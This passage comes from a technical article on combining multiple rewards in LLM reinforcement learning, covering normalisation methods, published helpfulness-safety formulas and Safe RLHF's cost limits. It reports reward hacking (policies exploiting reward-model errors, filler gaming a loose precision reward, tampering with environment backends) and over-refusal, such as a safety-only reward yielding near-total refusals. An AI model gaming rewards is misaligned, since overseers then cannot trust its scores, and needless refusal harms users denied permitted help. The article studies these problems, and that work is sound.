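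In a third test, the two rewards conflicted. One came from a general quality model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other was higher for answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the Llama model's quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO finished at 5.28 and 0.42, almost where it started. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying near the starting model as optimal when both goals are important. A developer who cared more about quality would disagree, but all the experiments used equal weights, so they don't show how well an unequal weight would work.

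### Does adding first lose information?

GDPO normalises each reward in the same way, then rescales the summed advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. For tool use, each response received a reward of 0 or 1 for format and a reward from −3 to 3 for content. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, against 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division by s scored 0% on format. One likely reason is that, without the division, a one-point difference in format has little effect compared with differences of up to six points in content on other prompts.

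For mathematics, one reward checked the final answer and the other checked that the response stayed within 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO broke the length limit less often than GRPO in all 15 comparisons and was more accurate in 10. Its biggest advantage in accuracy was on AIME, a competition for American school students, where a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. Before this training, the model scored 29.8% but broke the length limit 91.5% of the time, compared with 6.5% after GDPO. After about 400 steps of GRPO, the same model's correctness reward began to fall and its longest responses grew sharply, although the reward weights had not changed.

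Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) argue in *BalCapRL* that adding rewards before normalising them is flawed in principle. They trained models to describe images, with rewards for precision, coverage of a reference description and language quality. When the rewards are added first and the other responses in a group stay the same, a response's GRPO advantage depends only on its total reward, so rewards of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 have the same effect as three rewards of 0.6. They prove that normalising each reward separately doesn't give all such combinations the same advantage.

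The fact that different combinations of rewards can receive equal advantages is a weak objection to weighted sums. A developer who sets weights has declared that responses with equal totals are equally good, and the closed-form solution treats them that way too. Normalising each reward separately doesn't avoid the problem altogether. Within any one group, the result is still a weighted sum, with each weight divided by that reward's spread, so separate normalisation only changes which combinations receive equal advantages.

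An example from *GDPO* shows the limits of the remedy. Three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each response totals 1, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages for the two rewards also cancel exactly, though Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages here. The advantages are non-zero only for each reward taken alone. Liu and colleagues also show that GDPO can produce many more distinct advantage values than GRPO, but having more values does not necessarily bring training closer to the balance the developer wanted.

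The practical case for separate normalisation is stronger. Ye and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 43.3 on a benchmark of correct and complete descriptions. Their full method, with equal weights, raised the score to 52.0. Adding the same rewards together before normalisation lowered it to 38.0, below the starting score. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the finer detail in the training signal, but the reason may simply be that separate normalisation stops one reward from dominating the others.

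### A weight on a moving scale

After separate normalisation, a weight multiplies standard deviations rather than points of reward, and the size of a standard deviation changes as the model learns. Suppose a response scores 1 for following a safety rule and 0 for breaking it. The table shows the advantages that this rule alone produces in a group of 16 responses, with a weight of 1.

| Violations in the group | Advantage of a violator | Advantage of a complier | Gap |
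|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | −1.7 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 1 | −3.9 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| 0 | none | 0 | none |

When half the group breaks the rule, a violation counts as much as a drop of 2 standard deviations in an equally weighted helpfulness score. When only one of the 16 responses breaks it, the violation counts as much as a drop of 4.1, though the stated weight is the same. Some developers may welcome this heavy pressure on the last few violations, but it also magnifies grading mistakes. If all 16 responses follow the rule and the grader wrongly fails one, that response gets an advantage of −3.9, just as a real lone violation would.

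When violations become very rare, the weight seldom has any effect. If the policy breaks the rule 1% of the time, 85% of groups contain no violation, and in those groups the rule contributes nothing at any weight. A reward in this state has saturated. Ordinary GRPO has the same limitation, because a reward that doesn't vary within a group can't affect any response's advantage.

Liu and colleagues tested whether changing a weight changes the balance. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with a weight of 1 on correctness and a weight of 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 on length. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the length limit by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points with GDPO. Going from 0.75 to 0.5 didn't consistently raise the share. It clearly rose only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

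They explain this by the fact that a short answer is much easier to write than a correct one. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both algorithms reached a full length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped at first. The result resembles the earlier example of five models, where every weight between one third and two thirds selected the same model. The length reward was still easier to obtain after normalisation had put both rewards on the same scale.

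Changing the condition for the length reward worked better than changing its weight. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to responses that were also correct, so a short wrong answer earned nothing. With GDPO and equal weights, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The length weight also began to have a predictable effect once the model could no longer earn the length reward without answering correctly. Lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses with both algorithms.

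### Several imperfect rewards at once

Keeping every reward influential can lead to over-optimisation, where training pushes an imperfect score past the point where it still tracks human judgements. In an early study of this problem for combined rewards, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz and colleagues found that the point at which a reward stops being useful depends on how strongly the rewards correlate. A safe range measured for one reward alone may therefore be wrong for the combination. They addressed this by setting a limit for each reward and letting the weights adjust so that training doesn't push any score past its useful range.

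Normalising each reward separately has almost the opposite effect. As a reward approaches its ceiling, its spread usually shrinks, and dividing by the smaller spread restores its influence. The reward can therefore keep its full share of the update even when its remaining variation is mostly error, until that variation disappears.

A second reward can protect against errors in the first if it has enough influence. In the translation experiments, the accuracy score could have discouraged the model from writing English instead of Japanese, but it had too little influence when the raw scores were added together. More sampling made this worse. When Ichihara and colleagues increased the group size from 2 to 6 with Sarashina, a Japanese model, GRPO's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its accuracy score fell from 0.67 to 0.64, while neither of MO-GRPO's scores changed by more than 0.01.

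Ye and colleagues show that it can be hard to notice when one reward is restraining another. When they removed the reward for language quality, their model's score rose from 52.0 to 53.4 on a benchmark of correct descriptions, and from 75.0 to 76.3 on a test of how useful the descriptions are for answering questions. A developer who looked only at those two results would have set the language weight to zero. But the average length of the descriptions also rose, from 203 to 375, and their score in head-to-head comparisons with other models' descriptions fell from −12 to −51.

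They also tried a looser precision reward that gave credit for any statement that was true of the image, even if nobody could point to what it described. The model learned to fill its descriptions with fluent remarks about mood and composition, and its score for correct descriptions fell to 39.2, lower than before training. All three rewards still had equal weights. The failure came from what the precision reward measured, so changing the weights would not have addressed its cause.

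### Algorithms that move the weights

Some researchers let an algorithm adjust the weights at each training step or for each prompt. The method determines how much of the developer's stated preference remains.

One of the two methods in *Dynamic Reward Weighting* preserves the ratio between the stated weights because it multiplies the whole weighted sum by a single factor. That factor depends on the gain in hypervolume, which is the size of the region of scores that the checkpoints found so far match or beat. With two goals, hypervolume is an area. In the earlier table of five models, P (9 and 3), Q (7 and 7) and T (3 and 9) together cover an area of 61, measured from zero, and adding S (4 and 8) extends it to 62. The factor is 0.5 + 1.5 tanh(gain), so the gain of 1 from S gives 1.64, while no gain gives 0.5.

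With GRPO this multiplier should make no difference, because it scales Rⱼ, m and s equally and cancels, unless an implementation omits the division by s or adds something to the reward afterwards. The GRPO results are mixed enough to be consistent with this. The gains with accuracy-focused weights didn't carry over to the other two settings. With equal weights, average accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%, and with weights that favoured short and clear answers, the average answer grew from 650 tokens to 731. The method did better with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that in its basic form doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation. It improved accuracy, length and clarity together in two of the three settings.

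The other method in *Dynamic Reward Weighting* works without a stated preference. It starts from equal weights and computes how each goal would change the model's parameters. A goal gains weight if its change points in a similar direction to those of the other goals or is still large. The algorithm multiplies each weight by an exponential function of a measure that combines this agreement and size, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

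For Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, the weight on conciseness quickly fell from one third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. With GRPO, answers averaged 650 tokens, compared with 842 in a run that kept the conciseness weight fixed at 0.375, and accuracy was about 84% in both. The lower weight went with shorter answers, probably because the model had learned conciseness early and needed little further training on it. These weights therefore reflect where more training is useful rather than which goals matter most. *Dynamic Reward Weighting* proves that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded under certain assumptions, which keeps any goal's weight from vanishing, but the bound does not depend on the developer's preferences.

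*Preference Orchestrator* also replaces the developer's weights with ones that a network predicts for each prompt. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with four reward models and compared the predicted weights with fixed equal ones. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, was 47.3% with predicted weights and 41.4% with equal weights. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the rates were 63.5% and 44.2%. Equal weights were a poor baseline on Arena-Hard, since standard training with a single reward reached 55.3%.

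The paper also presents a theorem meant to show that predicted weights bring a policy closer to the ideal than fixed weights do. As printed, the theorem gives a lower bound on each method's distance from the ideal, and a lower bound can't show that a distance is small. The theorem also assumes that every prompt has one optimal set of weights. For disputed safety questions, this assumes away the disagreement that a stated weight is supposed to settle.

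Three of the same researchers later found evidence against deriving weights from reward scores. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to propose weights for each prompt while a language model learns to respond to them. One training signal pulls the proposed weights towards the normalised reward scores. The other favours weights under which the language model assigns high probability to its own best-scoring responses. Using the normalised reward scores alone as the weights gave worse results than using random weights.

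The full method did better. On conversations scored for helpfulness and harmlessness, its results lay outside those of the methods it was compared with, including rewarded soups. Users can still enter their own weights after training. During training, however, the second signal favours weights that are "easy", in the paper's word, for the current policy. Ease is a property of the model, and it could be a misleading guide for safety, since refusing is often the easiest way to be harmless.

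Max-min methods replace weights with the rule of doing as well as possible on whichever goal is doing worst. An earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a model this way. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to models already trained on one goal each, and searches only for the weights used to combine them. When a helpful, a harmless and a humorous model were combined with β at 0.1, the search gave the humorous model a weight of about zero.

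The combined model nevertheless beat the reference model on humour in 54.1% of comparisons, more often than on harmlessness (53.1%) or helpfulness (46.3%). Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmless model's already high humour reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT judges preferred the harmless model's humour to the reference model's only 46.3% of the time. MPO's lowest win rate, the 46.3% for helpfulness, was higher than the lowest from MaxMin-RLHF (44.6%) or from an equal average of the three models (44.8%). This made it the best of the three methods by the max-min rule, although it left the model less helpful than the reference model. The rule also builds in a preference, because once the scores share a scale, it treats a shortfall in humour as no less serious than an equal shortfall in harmlessness.

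## Which formulas have developers published for combining helpfulness and safety scores?

Developers have published several rules for combining helpfulness and safety scores, some of which use no weights. A sum adds the scores, a product multiplies them, and a switch uses only one of them. The table shows how each rule treats three possible answers to a risky request, with invented scores from 0 to 1. The sum gives both scores a weight of 0.5. The switch follows *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chat models. It uses the safety score if Meta has tagged the prompt as a safety prompt or if the answer's safety score is below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

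| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal sum | Product | Switch, untagged prompt | Switch, tagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The sum and the product both give the partial answer the highest score. The sum gives full compliance and refusal equal scores, while the product scores full compliance above refusal. The switch gives the highest score to full compliance if nobody has tagged the prompt, and to refusal if somebody has.

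### Sums

NVIDIA published a full set of weights in 2024. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had annotators rate about 21,000 answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a reward model to predict all five ratings and combined three of them into a "goodness" score:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

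This reward model predicts ratings instead of fitting comparisons, so its scores have a fixed scale and zero point, unlike Bradley–Terry scores. Even so, a point of coherence isn't necessarily worth as much as a point of correctness.

Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best separated preferred from rejected answers in RewardBench, a set of comparisons for testing reward models, so the weights don't reflect NVIDIA's priorities. They are also an inaccurate measure of each attribute's influence. Coherence has 24% of the total weight, but annotators' coherence ratings varied only half as much as their helpfulness and correctness ratings, so coherence accounts for about 14% of the weighted spread. Helpfulness and correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.94, so moving weight from one to the other would change little.

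Correctness has the largest weight, but training did not always improve it. Wang and colleagues measured correctness with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to false ones. Their starting model scored 0.603, then 0.563 after reinforcement learning on the goodness score. A second model scored 0.632 after a training round that used only helpfulness ratings, and 0.633 after a later round of DPO on pairs selected with the goodness formula. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reinforcement learning prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, the format that TruthfulQA uses.

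None of the five attributes is safety, but the smaller of their two reward models, built on Llama 3 70B, still chose the right answer in 92.8% of RewardBench's safety comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that helpful answers may tend to be safe ones. If so, the formula balances helpfulness and safety through the annotators' judgements, without a coefficient to control that balance.

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a larger reward model with the same five attributes and mentions that a weighted sum can combine them. The coefficients above come from experiments with the Llama 3 reward model, so they aren't evidence of what NVIDIA used for Nemotron-4. For later Nemotron models, NVIDIA addressed safety through the reward model's training data. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained the reward model on pairs in which the worse answer was either harmful or a needless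 refusal. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), it mixed safety prompts into the training data for a reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving helpfulness scores and a ranking.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also presents its reward as a sum:

reward = reasoning + general + language

The reasoning term is the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. The language term is the share of words in the model's written reasoning that are in the intended language. DeepSeek added it directly to the rest of the reward. It slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning that doesn't mix languages.

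DeepSeek uses the general term for both helpfulness and safety but never adds the two scores together. Each general question belongs to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and only the matching reward model scores the answer. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, while the safety model scores the reasoning as well.

DeepSeek trained with GRPO, so multiplying the safety model's scores by ten would increase safety's weight relative to the format and language terms, but not relative to helpfulness, which is not scored on the harmlessness questions. The balance between helpfulness and safety depends mainly on how often training uses each dataset. DeepSeek collected 66,000 helpfulness questions and 12,000 harmlessness questions. It used the general data and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning,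 because longer use could lead the policy to exploit errors in the reward models.

### Switches

DeepSeek's general term is really a switch operated by the dataset label. Meta's switch is more elaborate because it can also respond to the answer:

R = s if the prompt has a safety tag or s < 0.15
R = h otherwise

Here s is the safety score and h is the helpfulness score. Meta converted the result to log-odds and standardised it to balance it with a KL penalty. The penalty's coefficient was 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones.

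The threshold gives some protection on untagged prompts. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored that low. If the threshold worked equally well on untagged prompts, the rule would score almost half of the unsafe answers there on helpfulness alone.

A tiny change in the safety score can also change the reward a lot. On an untagged prompt, an answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.16 gets a reward of 0.9, but if its safety falls to 0.14, so does its reward. A reward of 0.14 still beats the refusal in the table, which gets 0.1 for its helpfulness. Raising the threshold to 0.3 would rank the partial answer first, with a reward of 0.5, but full compliance would still beat refusal by 0.2 to 0.1. The rule compares one answer's safety with another's helpfulness in these cases, which makes sense only if the two scores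 share a scale.

The switch matters less where the two reward models agree. On Meta's safety comparisons, many of which were close calls, the safety model matched annotators' choices 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The choice of model made more difference on pairs where annotators considered one answer significantly better, with rates of 94.3% and 89.9%.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler method that Reflection AI used to train an open model, in which a judge passes or fails each response. On a harmless request, answering passes, while refusing or steering the conversation elsewhere fails. On a harmful request, the outcomes are reversed. Reflection used five harmful tasks for every harmless one, and gave safety tasks a fixed 5% share of the reinforcement learning data for a model specialised in safety. It then trained a single model to imitate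 both that model and another specialised in reasoning and agentic work.

Reflection measured the balance after each stage on its own test conversations. Reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate on harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, both in relative terms. Merging then reversed much of this shift, lowering the refusal rate by 4.4% and raising compliance by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the net effect was about 3.5% more refusal of harmful requests and 1.6% less compliance with harmless ones. The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. A ratio of five harmful tasks to one harmless task might well push a model towards refusal, but only a run with a different ratio could confirm that it caused the initial shift.

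Model size also affected the results. In early versions, Reflection enlarged the safety-trained model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters while keeping the data and training recipe the same. The over-refusal rate fell by 48.7% in relative terms, and the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares two formulas, starting from Qwen3-4B in both cases. Qwen3Guard is a classifier that labels prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. The safety-only formula gave the model 1 point if the classifier judged both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid formula used another model's helpfulness score, but capped it at −10 for unsafe output and at −5 for refusals. The table gives results without extended reasoning.

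| Qwen3-4B | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Safety-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The safety-only reward produced a model that refused almost everything. The hybrid reward prevented this, but the measured loss in safety depends on which model judges the answers. WildGuard, another safety classifier, rated the hybrid model almost as safe as the safety-only model, while Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, rated 13.5% of the hybrid model's answers unsafe. With extended reasoning, the hybrid model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

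The Qwen team used GSPO, which, like GRPO, standardises rewards within a group, so capping unsafe output at −10 and refusals at −5 doesn't make training treat unsafe output as twice as bad. Suppose half the answers in a group are unsafe and score −10, and the other half are refusals and score −5. The advantages are −1 and +1, as they would be if refusals scored −9. If a group is instead half refusals and half helpful, safe answers, the refusals have a negative advantage. The caps therefore mostly rank unsafe output lowest, refusals above it, and safe answers highest. Even this order isn't guaranteed, since a refusal with a helpfulness score of −12 ranks below unsafe output that scores −10.

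When a model uses tools, the harm may lie in its actions rather than its text. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) rewards the share of required criteria that the model meets, minus a term for prohibited content. If the model causes an unrequested side effect or makes a prohibited change to its environment, the reward becomes 0.25c − 0.25, where c appears to be the same share. A model that completes the whole task but causes a side effect earns 0, the same as a model that achieves nothing and does no damage. Each further criterion the model meets still adds a quarter of the normal reward. If the model tries to tamper with the environment's backend or inject instructions, the reward is −0.25, however much of the task it completes.

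### OpenAI's product

OpenAI has published a formula that multiplies the two scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI used it to train GPT-5. For each prompt related to safety, the reward is

r = h × s

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer that complies fully with OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score s of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by explaining why the model can't comply and offering safe alternatives.

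The formula has no weights, and multiplying either score by a constant wouldn't change the order of the answers. Shifting a score's zero point can change the order, which it couldn't do in a sum. Adding 0.5 to every helpfulness score turns h × s into h × s + 0.5s, which is the old reward plus a separate reward for safety. In the opening table, full compliance would then score 0.28 and refusal 0.60, reversing their order. The choice of what counts as zero helpfulness therefore partly determines how much safety counts, as a safety weight does in a sum.

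This is why the credit for indirect help matters. The refusal in the table scores less than full compliance because its helpfulness is only 0.1. A refusal that points the user to something useful might have a helpfulness of 0.4 and score 0.40, close to the partial answer's 0.45.

OpenAI previously trained its reasoning models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show that this decision can depend on how the request is worded. One of those models, o3, gave full technical details in reply to a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but refused when they asked for the same information in words that sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the specifications when asked the first version and offered, among other things, to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

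To test the new approach, they trained two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training, using a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. They also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, though those two models differ in many other ways. For each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, an AI grader judged four answers from each model.

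In the controlled pair, the new training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which ask for information that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Safety was similar on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Helpfulness, scored from 1 to 4 for safe answers only, rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones.

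Unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On the same prompts, safety was unchanged in the controlled pair, and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

The gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the grading scale. A bare refusal got 1 point, a refusal with safety advice got 2, and concrete alternatives got 3, which is close to what the new reward encourages. The human evaluation is stronger evidence, because the reviewers used their own judgement and never saw OpenAI's policy. Three to five people compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts, most of which sought a view on illicit behaviour.

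| Comparison | Safe, refusal training | Safe, new training | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The controlled comparison supports the new safety training as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying h and s. The training also included example answers in three styles: direct, high-level but safe, and refusal with alternatives. A model trained on the same examples with a weighted sum of h and s might have done as well or better.

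### What no weight can change

In the opening example, a weighted sum picks the partial answer whenever the weight on helpfulness is between 0.2 and about 0.64. A developer who wants that answer can therefore get it without multiplying the scores. The rules differ more on other choices, where adjusting the weights doesn't help.

Suppose two answers both have a safety score of 0, but one would help an attacker much more, so their helpfulness scores are 0.9 and 0.3. A sum with any positive weight on helpfulness gives the more helpful answer a higher score. If every answer in a group is dangerous, training on the sum therefore makes the model better at giving dangerous help. The product of the two scores is 0 for both answers, so training on it does not have this effect.

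Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives an evasive refusal with no helpfulness a 0, the same as a detailed guide to building a weapon. Weighting the scores by raising each to a power doesn't fix this, because zero to any positive power is still zero. OpenAI's formula can rank refusals above dangerous answers only if the helpfulness model gives refusals a score above 0.

A weighted sum also can't distinguish policies with the same average scores, because averages don't show whether the same answers are both helpful and safe. Suppose one policy complies fully with half of the risky requests and refuses the rest, averaging 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety. Another gives answers that all score 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety. Every weighted sum rates these policies equally, but multiplying the two scores for each answer and then averaging gives the first policy 0.14 and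 the second 0.30.

A formula that switches between the two scores uses only one of them at a time. On a tagged prompt in Llama 2, the refusal scores 1.0 and the partial answer 0.9, so the refusal wins however much more helpful the partial answer is. Changing the 0.15 threshold makes no difference, because it applies only to untagged prompts.

### How much developers disclose

The balance that a formula implies also depends on the spread of the scores, the strength of the KL penalty and the mix of prompts. NVIDIA released the ratings behind HelpSteer2 along with the weights, so outsiders can check how much each attribute varies. OpenAI published its exact formula, but the main text of its paper gives neither the distribution of the two scores nor the share of safety prompts in GPT-5's training.

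No question in DeepSeek-R1's training receives both a helpfulness score and a safety score, so the procedure doesn't need a weight between them, and none is published. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA sorted safety-sensitive requests by the kind of response they need, such as a helpline number, a refusal with a brief explanation, or an answer to only the harmless part. That step doesn't need a weight either, though another stage could still use one.

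Claude 3.7 Sonnet is harder to classify. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for the model reports a preference for answers that are both more helpful and within policy, without explicitly optimising a combined score. Anthropic may have used no coefficient, or one that the card doesn't mention.

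## How does Safe RLHF replace a fixed weight with a safety limit?

With all of these formulas, the developer fixes the rule for combining the scores before training starts. In Safe RLHF, from Dai and colleagues at Peking University, the developer instead sets a ceiling on the policy's average harmfulness score. The training algorithm raises the weight on safety while that score is above the ceiling and lowers it while the score is below.

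Reinforcement learning researchers had used such ceilings for years. Dai and colleagues believe they were the first to bring them into RLHF, though Moskovitz and colleagues used limits to counter over-optimisation at around the same time.

### Labels for harm and for helpfulness

Safe RLHF starts with annotators marking each response, on its own, as safe or unsafe. The guidelines list 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and a response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. Annotators then rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The categories and the separate rankings come from *BeaverTails* (2023), which also describes an early Safe RLHF run.

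The safe-or-unsafe mark records whether each response is dangerous, which the rankings do not. Two responses to a question about murder may both be dangerous, but a ranking records only which is worse.

Separating the questions also made annotators more consistent. They agreed 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% of the time about safety, compared with 62% when Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference. These rates are still modest, since guessing between two responses would produce agreement about half the time. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones.

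Dai and colleagues then ran ordinary RLHF on overall preferences, using the responses from their first round. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. The two runs differed in both the labels and the training algorithm, so this result doesn't show how much the separate labels contributed.

### A cost model with a meaningful zero

A limit on a score needs a meaningful zero point. The zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary and can differ between prompts, so a response that scores −3 could be safe for one prompt and harmful for another.

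Safe RLHF uses the safe-or-unsafe marks to fix the zero point. For a pair in which response h is more harmful than response l, the loss for the cost model C is

loss = −ln σ(C(h) − C(l)) − ln σ(s_h · C(h)) − ln σ(s_l · C(l))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), and s is +1 for a response that annotators marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The part with C(h) − C(l) is the usual Bradley–Terry loss for the ranking. The other two parts penalise an unsafe response with a negative cost and a safe response with a positive one.

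Suppose h is unsafe with a cost of 2, and l is safe with a cost of −1. The ranking contributes 0.05 to the loss, and the unsafe and safe marks contribute 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the ranking's contribution at 0.05 but raises the total to 4.07, because the safe response now has a cost of 4. The marks therefore stop the costs from drifting up or down together.

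Dai and colleagues interpret zero as the cost of an imaginary response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with cost C then has probability σ(C) of being more harmful than this boundary case. For example, a cost of −3 gives a probability of about 5%.

These probabilities are only approximate, because the ranking also affects the costs. Suppose annotators marked two responses safe, and the less harmful one has a cost of −4. The safe label pushes the other response's cost down, while the ranking pushes it up, away from −4. These effects balance at a cost of −2, which corresponds to a 12% probability of being unsafe, even if every annotator would call that response safe.

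Dai and colleagues tested the value of the marks by training a model on the harmlessness rankings alone. With zero as the boundary, this model classified only 55.4% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe. The costs of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no other boundary would have worked. The full cost model classified 95.6% correctly in the first round, and it also predicted the rankings more accurately (74.5% against 69.5%).

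### From every response to an average

Ideally, the policy would be as helpful as possible without ever producing a response with a positive cost:

maximise E[R(y, x)], subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

Here R is the helpfulness reward model. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so training can't rule out every harmful response. Dai and colleagues therefore put the limit on the average cost:

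maximise J_R = E[R(y, x)], subject to J_C = E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d. If d is 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower. The average can meet this limit even if some responses are harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that even the average will meet the limit.

### From a limit to a weight

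Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a score and can't handle a limit directly. Dai and colleagues use a standard technique from optimisation, the Lagrangian method, to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of [−J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ)]

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. If a policy exceeds the limit, J_C is positive, and a large enough λ can make the expression as high as we like. No such policy can be the minimum. If a policy is below the limit, J_C is negative and the maximum is at λ = 0, where only helpfulness counts. The solution is therefore the most helpful policy that meets the limit.

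At any point in training, λ is an ordinary weight. When λ is 2, training maximises the helpfulness score minus twice the cost. The method differs from a fixed weighted sum only in that the algorithm adjusts the weight during training, instead of the developer setting it beforehand.

In the earlier example of a risky request, reversing the sign of the safety scores gives costs of 2 for reply A, which complies, and −2 for reply B, which refuses. Their helpfulness scores stay at 3 and −1. If the policy complies with probability p, the average cost is 4p − 2. A limit of −1 therefore allows a compliance rate of up to 25%. The closed-form solution gives the λ that produces that rate if the reference model chooses each reply half the time.

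| Limit on average cost | Compliance rate | λ when β = 1 | λ when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 25% | 1.27 | 1.03 |
| −1.5 | 12.5% | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| −1.9 | 2.5% | 1.92 | 1.09 |

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result behind the table. When training includes a KL penalty and some policy does better than the limit requires, the best policy under the limit is also the best policy for one particular fixed λ, so setting a limit indirectly chooses a weight.

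Setting a limit can be much easier than setting λ directly. At β = 0.1, a developer who wants to halve the compliance rate from 25% to 12.5% would have to raise a fixed λ by about 2%. Changing the limit from −1 to −1.5 halves the rate at either value of β. With a limit, the compliance rate also doesn't depend on the scale of the helpfulness scores. If those scores double, the policy still complies 25% of the time under a limit of −1, because λ rises to compensate.

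The result still depends on the cost model's scale. If the costs double while the limit stays at −1, the compliance rate rises to 37.5%. The result also depends on the zero point, which has no effect on a weighted sum. If 1 were added to every cost in the example, the policy could meet the limit of −1 only by refusing every time.

A limit can also be impossible to meet. In the example, no mixture of A and B has an average cost below −2, so a limit of −2.5 would make λ rise forever. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the problem of Dai and colleagues as the standard one, but caps λ to prevent this.

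### One step of training

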